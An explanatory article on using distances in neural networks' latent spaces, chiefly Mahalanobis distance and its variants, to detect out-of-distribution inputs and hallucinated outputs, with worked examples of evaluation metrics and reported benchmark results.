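# Latent-space deviation as a signal of out-of-distribution inputs and hallucinated outputs

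## What is latent-space deviation, and how does a detector use it?

Latent-space deviation is the distance between the internal vector that a neural network computes for one input and the vectors it computes for normal data. Researchers treat a large distance as a warning that the input may be unlike the training data and that the network's output deserves less trust. The idea of looking for unusual data is older than neural networks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. More recent work applies the idea to language models, in the hope that their internal vectors are also unusual when they give false answers.

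### Representations

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. At an internal layer, the space is called a latent space, and the point is the input's representation, also called its features or hidden state.

For a concrete case, take an image classifier that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It is a ResNet, a common design for image networks, with 34 layers, and its training data were CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For an image $x$, the penultimate layer (the last one before the class scores) outputs a vector $f(x)$. The final layer holds a weight vector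 $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and from these it computes a logit, or raw score, $z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

When Lee and colleagues projected the vectors $f(x)$ of the test images onto a plane, the ten classes formed ten clearly separate clusters. For this network, a normal input is one whose vector lands in or near a cluster.

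Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring deviation. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog whose fur resembles a particular cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than other breeds of cat are. Researchers hope that a trained network's internal layers arrange images by content instead.

A language model computes representations of text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ of length $L$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

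$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Every layer computes a hidden state at each token position, and the last layer's hidden state yields one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A forty-token answer therefore gives forty points in each layer's latent space, where the image gave one. To produce one score per answer, a detector has to pick a token or average over several. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) lists this need to combine token scores as one reason generated text is harder to assess than a classification.

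### What counts as out of distribution

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, or as other reference data chosen as normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no exact definition in earlier work and wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors. They define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has effectively none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD when the reference is a collection of labelled animal pictures. The definition is strict, because a distribution that overlaps a good deal with the reference doesn't count as OOD even if the two plainly differ.

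*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes two separate axes along which a distribution can change. A semantic shift introduces new classes or subjects, as when a driving system that recognizes only cars and pedestrians encounters a bicycle. A covariate shift changes the appearance of existing classes, as when the same system runs at night. For inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$ that also changes $P(X)$, and a covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ alone.

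Most detection research aims to detect semantic shift, because people usually want a network to cope with changes in appearance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be better to reject anything unlike the training images. Whether a detector is wrong to flag the blurry dog therefore depends on the application.

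Researchers also sort OOD data by how closely they resemble the normal data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, but from other classes. Their far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenery. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD data differ from the normal data only in semantics, while far-OOD data also differ visibly in style. The distinction is less principled for ImageNet. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues gave up on separating near from far by meaning and instead called a dataset near-OOD if existing detectors did badly on it. Near-OOD data on that benchmark are therefore harder to detect by definition.

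An anomaly differs slightly from an OOD input. Ruff and colleagues define it as a point in a region where normal data have low probability, $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small $\tau$. If the normal data are cats, a dog and a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, are both anomalies, but only the dog comes from another distribution. Some authors reserve "anomaly" for the dog and call the LaPerm an "outlier", but usage varies, and Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. Deviation scores don't separate them either. A large distance shows that a point is unusual, but distance alone cannot show whether the point is a rare member of the normal distribution or comes from another one.

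### Why output confidence is not enough

The probability a classifier assigns to its chosen class is an unreliable measure of how far to trust its answer, because softmax divides all the probability among the classes in the training data and cannot assign any to "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it a cat or a dog with high probability.

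Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network's probability for one class tend to 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As an input $x$ is scaled to $\alpha x$ with growing $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region that extends to infinity. There the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax exponentiates that gap. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, but it assumes unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and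 a maximum. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, gives nearly equal probability to every class far from the data.

Classifiers can be highly confident on strange images in practice. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Their paper is still the starting point for detectors that use the top probability. Its method, maximum softmax probability, scores each input by its largest class probability and flags inputs with low scores. The term "out-of-distribution detection" also comes from this paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

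The method works better than one might expect from the 91%, because real digits get even higher probabilities. A randomly chosen real digit gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The figure was 95% for CIFAR-10 pictures against photographs of scenes, and 85% for handwritten digits against printed letters. It fell to 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested against weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training data. The probability is often a decent way to rank inputs, even though a single value is a poor guide. Nine years later, Li and colleagues still rate the method as highly competitive.

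The ten probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier keep only part of the information in the penultimate layer's output $f(x)$. Two vectors $f(x)$ that lie far apart can produce identical logits, so an input can be far from every cluster and still have ordinary probabilities. A detector can measure distance in the latent space to catch such inputs.

### The detector in four steps

Detectors of this kind differ in their details and share a common procedure.

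1. Choose a layer. For image classifiers this is typically the penultimate one. With a language model one must also choose the tokens.
2. Describe the reference set, the examples whose representations define what counts as normal. One can run them through the network and keep a summary, such as the mean and spread of each class, or store the vectors themselves.
3. Score the new point. The network computes the new input's representation, and the detector turns its position relative to the reference set into a deviation score $S(x)$. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's own spread.
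4. Compare the score with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$ the detector flags the input, and otherwise lets it pass. One can set $\lambda$ with normal data alone, for instance so that 95% of held-out normal examples pass.

The procedure requires no retraining, and computing the score adds little to the network's ordinary computation. The second step is harder to satisfy. Vashurin and colleagues note that methods which model the training data need access to those data, which users of a commercial language model rarely have. Lee and colleagues reverse the sign of the score by using the negative of the squared distance, so a high value means a normal input.

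### Hallucination

With language models, a detector often looks for bad outputs. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source, but studies differ on which errors count. Vashurin and colleagues use the word for fabricated claims and list incorrect predictions and low-quality text as separate problems. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses both a narrow and a broad criterion in its experiments. For summaries, it measures whether the source document supports the text. For exam questions and arithmetic problems, it measures accuracy, so the detector should catch any incorrect answer.

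The two standards can give different verdicts on the same sentence. If a summary of a news article adds the correct year of an election that the article never dates, the addition is true but unsupported by the source. A mistake in long division gives a false answer, though few people would call it a fabrication. A detector's results therefore depend on which standard was used to label the examples. It is also unclear whether either kind of failure should produce an unusual representation, since a model can give a false answer to an ordinary prompt.

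### How to grade a detector

Suppose a model answers medical questions, and its reference set also consists of medical questions. The model receives ten new questions, six on medicine (ID) and four on tax law (OOD). The scores and outcomes below are invented.

| Deviation score | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | tax | wrong |
| 9 | tax | wrong |
| 8 | medical | right |
| 7 | tax | right |
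| 6 | medical | wrong |
| 5 | medical | right |
| 4 | medical | right |
| 3 | tax | wrong |
| 2 | medical | right |
| 1 | medical | right |

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. With the four tax questions as positives and the six medical questions as negatives, there are 24 pairs. The tax questions at 10 and 9 each outscore all six medical ones, the one at 7 outscores five, and the one at 3 outscores two, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Detecting wrong answers is a different task, even with the same scores. With wrong answers as positives, the wrong answer scores higher in 18 of 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75.

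TNR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs caught when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. Here all six medical questions must pass, because five out of six is only 83%, so the threshold has to lie above 8. The detector then catches the tax questions that score 10 and 9 and misses the other two, for a TNR of 50%. This measure can make a detector look much worse than AUROC does on the same data. When Lee and colleagues tested the maximum-softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.90 and its TNR at 95% TPR was only 32%.

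The false positive rate at 95% TPR equals one minus the TNR, provided both treat the same group as positive. Lee and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, which gives a false positive rate of 50% in the example. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so the detector must catch all four tax questions. That requires lowering the threshold to 3, at which point the detector wrongly flags four of the six medical questions, a false positive rate of 67%.

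The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) suits selective generation, in which a system withholds the answers that a score marks as least reliable. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, set out the calculation for programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. One withholds the highest-scoring answers step by step, records the average quality of the rest, and compares the area under that curve with two others:

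$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle withholds the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers in this ideal order, and a PRR of 0 means the order is random. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains that a PRR below 0 means the score tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones.

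In the example, six of ten answers are right, so average quality starts at 0.60. Withholding one to five answers by score gives 0.67, 0.75, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.80. Quality dips because the third and fourth answers withheld, with scores of 8 and 7, are right. The oracle gives 0.67, 0.75, 0.86, 1 and 1, while random withholding stays at 0.60 on average. The gains over 0.60 total 0.598 for the score and 1.274 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.598/1.274, or 0.47.

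PRR also accepts graded measures of quality, such as how well a source supports a summary, which is one reason it is used with language models. Its weakness is that the value depends on where the calculation stops, so two published values are comparable only if they share a cut-off. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* computes PRR up to the point where 50% of answers are withheld, on the grounds that nobody would discard more. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one dataset and 30% for another, to match how common hallucinations are in each, while Kumar and colleagues define the curve over the whole range. For the ten invented answers, PRR is 0.70 over the first 30%, 0.47 over the first 50% and 0.56 over the whole range.

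## How is distance from normal data measured?

The simplest deviation score is the ordinary, or Euclidean, distance between a new point and the average of the normal data. It counts every direction equally, so it works poorly for representations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. A point three units from the average can be routine along one axis and extremely rare along another.

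### Distance in units of spread

Suppose the normal data in a two-dimensional latent space follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with this mean and covariance matrix:

$$\mu = (0, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances along the two axes, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The zeros mean that the two coordinates vary independently. The data form an ellipse four times as wide as it is tall. For a representation $h = f(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

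$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

which in this case is just $h_1^2/4 + h_2^2/0.25$.

By Euclidean distance, the point (3, 0) is farther from the mean than (0, 2), at 3 units versus 2. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because it accounts for the spread along each axis. The point (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations out along the wide axis, which gives a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations out along the narrow axis, which gives 4/0.25 = 16.

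For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of normal points whose squared distance exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so 5% of them have a squared distance above $t = -2\ln 0.05 = 5.99$. A detector with this cut-off passes (3, 0) and flags (0, 2). In $d$ dimensions the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so the cut-off grows with $d$ and reaches about 566 at $d = 512$. These cut-offs are correct only if the data are Gaussian. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, thought that assumption might be too strong for a related distance, and they compared each new distance with those of held-out normal data instead.

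Real covariance matrices have non-zero entries off the diagonal, but one can always rotate the axes until those entries vanish. The new axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the variance along the $i$-th is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If $y_i$ is the point's coordinate along that axis, measured from the mean, then

$$D^2(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The Mahalanobis distance combines deviations along each direction and gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary less, so a small deviation there can add a lot to the distance. Much of the disagreement over this measure is about whether those low-variance directions help or hurt detection.

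### One mean per class, one covariance for all

A classifier's representations form a cluster for each class, so a single mean won't do. Lee and colleagues compute one mean for each class $c$ from its $N_c$ training examples, and one covariance matrix from all $N$ examples together:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

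The deviation score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$S(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps when each class has few training examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the penultimate layer of a 34-layer ResNet outputs 512 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a separate matrix for each class would have zero variance in some directions, and the distance calculation would fail because it divides by the variance.

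Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, which links the Gaussian model to the softmax classifier. Suppose that class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data and that its representations follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ at a point $h$ is proportional to $\beta_c$ times $e$ raised to this exponent:

$$-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

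The term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when one divides by the sum over classes. The result is

$$P(y=c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'}^\top h + b_{c'}}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \ln\beta_c$$

which is exactly a softmax classifier.

The converse does not follow, because a softmax classifier gives the probability of each class at a point $h$ but does not restrict $p(h)$, the density of data there. For example, if two equally common classes on a line are both Gaussian with variance 1 and have means at −1 and 1, the probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-2h})$. If every data point more than 3 units from zero is then discarded, the remaining data are no longer Gaussian, but the same formula still gives the correct class probabilities. So a softmax classifier's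 good performance does not show that its representations are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be.

Their evidence is that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. This shows that the means and the shared covariance separate the classes well. But it is weak evidence that each cluster has a Gaussian shape, which matters because a detector relies on the density far from the means.

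More direct checks have contradicted the assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard test of multivariate normality to the representations of each class and rejected normality at the 5% level. With thousands of images, such a test can reject normality over small departures, so the kind of departure matters more than the rejection. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, give a geometric reason to doubt the shared covariance. A softmax layer multiplies $h$ by each class's weight vector, so the direction of $h$ largely decides the class. The clusters therefore tend to stretch outwards from the origin in different directions, and ellipses of the same shape and orientation cannot fit them all. They show this for a handwritten-digit classifier with only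 two penultimate features.

To find out why the score works, Kamoi and Kobayashi ordered the 512 latent directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet by variance. A new classifier using only the top nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as one using all 512, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But for detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution, the distance over those 503 low-variance directions matched the full score, and the distance over the top nine did worse. Fitting a single Gaussian to all the data, without class labels, also worked about as well as fitting one per class. These results suggest that the score works more because unusual images vary in directions where normal images barely do than because of the class structure in its derivation.

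### Repairs to the Gaussian score

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern on a harder task, detecting CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier. The OOD images lay farther out than normal images only along the 120 directions with the most variance. They resembled normal images along the other directions, which obscured the difference because the distance is a sum over all directions.

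Uninformative directions can hide an unusual input. For Gaussian data, each direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 2. Five hundred uninformative directions therefore add about 500, with a standard deviation of 32. An input that lies four standard deviations out in one informative direction adds only 16, half the standard deviation of that noise, so it is easy to miss.

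Relative Mahalanobis distance, the remedy that Ren and colleagues propose, subtracts the distance to a background distribution:

$$S(x) = \min_c \left[ D_c^2(h) - D_0^2(h) \right]$$

$D_c^2$ is the squared distance to class $c$, as before, and $D_0^2$ uses the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of the whole training set, ignoring labels. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class and background Gaussians are almost the same, so their contributions cancel. Where the classes do differ, the gaps between their means add to the variance in $\Sigma_0$, so less of the deviation is subtracted. Apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the score is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the probability of $h$ under the training data as a whole with its probability under the best-fitting class.

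The formula implies that if an input is unusual in a direction where the classes agree, the subtraction may cancel the deviation along with the noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers largely through low-variance directions, with or without class labels, so this could weaken detection of far-OOD inputs. The correction makes most sense for near-OOD inputs, for which Ren and colleagues designed it. A later method, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusts the covariance matrix and can be combined with either the plain or the relative distance.

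Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace another weakness to the length of the vectors. If the vectors of a class were Gaussian in many dimensions, their lengths would hardly vary. The squared length is a sum over all the directions, in which chance variations mostly average out, so the lengths should fall close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the 1,024-dimensional vectors of SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier. The actual lengths varied far more, both within classes and from one class to another.

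They also measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as an average squared relative deviation over all directions. This deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance was already known to work well. The Gaussian model therefore fits some networks reasonably well and others poorly, even when they classify about equally well.

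In SwinV2-B, short vectors got small distances whether or not the input was normal. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors fail to flag plain black or single-colour images. Such images contain little variation, so they often activate the network weakly and produce short vectors.

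Mahalanobis++ scales every vector to unit length before anything else:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

The means, the covariance and the distance all use $\hat h$, which is $h$ scaled to unit length, so only the direction of $h$ affects the result. For example, (6, 8) and (3, 4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Scaling lowered SwinV2-B's variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the rejected normal images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

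Scaling all feature vectors to the same length helps only when their original lengths don't fit a Gaussian. It improved detection for 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tried, and two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose vector lengths already behaved as a Gaussian would predict. Scaling also prevents the detector from catching an input whose vector differs from normal ones only in length.

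### Scores without a Gaussian

Sun and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the clusters by keeping the training vectors themselves. For a new input they scale the vector to unit length, find the $k$-th closest training vector $\hat h_{(k)}$, and use the distance to it:

$$S(x) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

They reverse the sign, so in their paper a high value means a normal input. They set $k$ to 50 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

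The distance works as an estimate of density, because a ball around a point must be larger to contain $k$ training vectors where data are sparse. In a sample of 10,000 points from the two-dimensional Gaussian above, without the scaling, the fiftieth-nearest point is about 0.18 units from (3, 0) and about 1 unit from (0, 2). By this measure, (0, 2) is again much more unusual than (3, 0), and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the covariance.

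Scaling the vectors to unit length is essential. In the network that Sun and colleagues studied, normal inputs had longer vectors than OOD inputs, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Normal images could therefore look isolated without scaling, and in one ImageNet test the false positive rate at 95% TPR was 61 percentage points higher without it. The squared distance between unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the method in effect compares angles. Müller and Hein found that normal inputs do not have longer vectors in every network, which is another reason to exclude length from the score.

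Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier would if it used estimated densities instead of the true ones. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of normal data. Real OOD inputs cluster in particular places, sometimes beside a normal class, so the theorem is better read as a justification for the density estimate than as a guarantee of performance. The method also does not scale distances by the variance, so all directions count equally and only the arrangement of the stored points reflects the spread of the data.

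Another method is to measure how far a vector lies outside the main subspace, the flat region that contains most of the variation in the training data. The part of the vector outside this subspace is called the residual. In the two-dimensional example, the main subspace is the horizontal axis, so the point (3, 0) has a residual of length 0 and (0, 2) has a residual of length 2. Sjögren and Trygg use this length directly as their score. They set the number of dimensions in the subspace by choosing how much of the training variance it should explain.

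Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the residual with the logits, because some OOD inputs stand out in feature space but not in the logits, and others the other way round. *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation. It first shifts the origin of the latent space to absorb the constants $b_c$ of the final layer. The main subspace is then the span of the leading eigenvectors of $F^\top F$, where the rows of $F$ are the shifted training vectors. If $r(x)$ is the length of an input's residual, the method adds a "virtual" logit $\alpha\, r(x)$ for an imaginary OOD class and applies softmax to the extended list:

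$$S(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_c e^{z_c}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c z_c(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

The sums in $\alpha$ run over training examples. $\alpha$ puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones, so that its average over the training examples equals the average of their largest real logits.

If the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual is 2, $\alpha$ is 5. An input with logits 8, 3 and 1 and a residual of 1 then gets a virtual logit of 5 and a score of 0.05. Another input has the same three logits but a residual of 2.4, so it gets a virtual logit of 12 and a score of 0.98. ViM does not need to invert a covariance matrix.

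### When the covariance is hard to estimate

The Mahalanobis distance is fragile because it requires inverting the covariance matrix. That matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate in 512 dimensions and about 2.1 million in 2,048 dimensions. When examples are scarce, the smallest eigenvalues come out too small, and because the distance divides by them, a harmless deviation can produce an enormous score. With fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the inverse doesn't exist.

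Covariance shrinkage is the usual statistical remedy. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\, I$$

The factor $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, so shrinkage pulls every eigenvalue towards the average and leaves none at zero. The table shows how this changes the squared distances in the two-dimensional example, where the average variance is 2.125.

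| $\gamma$ | Point (3, 0) | Point (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 16.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.36 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 1.88 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the score is a rescaled Euclidean distance, and (3, 0) is again the more unusual point. A little shrinkage protects against dividing by badly estimated variances, but too much removes the sensitivity to low-variance directions that was the reason for using the Mahalanobis distance. The right amount depends on how many examples the reference set has per dimension.

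Sjögren and Trygg also describe projecting the vectors onto the main subspace and computing the Mahalanobis distance there, where the smaller covariance matrix is always invertible. However, this distance ignores everything outside the subspace, which is the part that their own score and ViM measure.

### Perturbed inputs and the choice of layer

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to their basic score. The first alters the input slightly before scoring it. If $\hat c$ is the nearest class, the altered input is

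$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, D_{\hat c}^2(f(x))\right)$$

Each pixel moves up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction brings the representation closer to the class mean. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) explains that this helps because the distance typically changes faster for normal inputs than for OOD ones, so the same pixel change brings normal inputs closer by a larger amount and widens the gap between the two groups.

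The second refinement uses more than one layer. Lee and colleagues compute separate means, a separate covariance and a separate score $S_\ell$ at the end of each block of layers $\ell$, then add the scores with weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, S_\ell(x)$$

In an image network, each block outputs a grid of values for every feature, and the method averages each grid to get one number per feature. Lower layers sometimes separated OOD images from normal ones better than the last layer. Together, the two refinements raised the TNR at 95% TPR from 55% to 96% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD data.

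That gain depended on OOD data. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and fitted the weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD collection that they later tested on. In practice one rarely knows what OOD inputs will look like, so they repeated the fitting with adversarial examples, which are normal images with small changes designed to fool the network, in place of the OOD images. The method still beat the other methods, but the TNR of the CIFAR-10 ResNet on house numbers fell to 76%.

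Anthony and Kamnitsas doubt that there is a single best layer or set of layer weights. They trained a ResNet to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays, pasted artificial marks onto held-out scans and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. Grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and the ideal layer weights for one made detection of the other worse. The best depth also varied for real differences between scans. Pacemakers were easiest to detect at one depth in a network trained only on scans without medical devices, and women's scans were easiest to detect at another depth in a network trained only on men's scans. In both cases, the last hidden layer, which is the usual choice, performed close to chance.

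A plausible reason is that the later layers keep what the classifier needs and lose much of the rest, which may include a mark irrelevant to the diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors side by side. They split the network into four parts and standardise each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training data, so that no layer dominates. They add the scores within each part and flag a scan if any of the four totals passes its threshold.

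False alarms accumulate in such a system. Four independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs would together flag about 19%, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for thresholds on the same OOD tasks they reported results for, and describe those results as an upper bound on what the system could achieve. Using only the penultimate layer is convenient and needs no OOD data, but the X-ray results show that it can miss changes that are easy to detect a few layers earlier.

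### What each method stores and computes

The methods differ more in how much memory they need than in how much arithmetic they do. The table compares them for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate features, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

| Method | What it keeps from the reference set | Numbers stored | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
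| Mahalanobis | class means, one matrix | 6.2 million | distance to every class mean |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a background mean and matrix | 10.4 million | the same, plus one background distance |
| Mahalanobis++ | class means, one matrix | 6.2 million | scaling, then distance to every class mean |
| Nearest neighbour, all images | every training vector | 2.6 billion | search through the stored vectors |
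| Nearest neighbour, 1% of images | a random sample of vectors | 26 million | search through the sample |
| ViM | main directions, new origin, $\alpha$ | up to 4.2 million | one projection, one extra logit |

Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour method detected OOD inputs about as well with a random 1% of the training images, and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, as it did with the full set. Sampling makes the method more practical, since the full set's 2.6 billion numbers take up about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. They measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for the network with a plain softmax score, 10.3 with a search through all the vectors, 7.0 with a search through the 1% sample, and 35.8 with their Mahalanobis detector.

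Much of that last figure may be due to implementation. Multiplying $h$ once by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the Mahalanobis distance into a Euclidean one, and the result can then be compared with 1,000 class means transformed in advance. This takes about six million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the network itself. Input perturbation takes more computation because it requires a backward pass through the network to find the gradient and then a second forward pass. The full version by Lee and colleagues does this separately for every layer in the sum.

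## How well does distance identify out-of-distribution inputs?

Lee and colleagues reported near-perfect detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 2018, but the distance alone accounted for only part of that result. In their test of a CIFAR-10 ResNet on images of house numbers, the best competing method was ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant, alters the pixels slightly to raise the largest softmax probability, and uses that probability as the score.

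| Score | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5% | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, perturbed inputs | 92.3% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 96.4% | 0.99 |

The plain distance did better than softmax confidence but scored 32 points lower than ODIN. The comparison with ODIN isn't quite even, since only ODIN perturbs its inputs. When both methods used perturbed inputs, the distance scored about 6 points higher.

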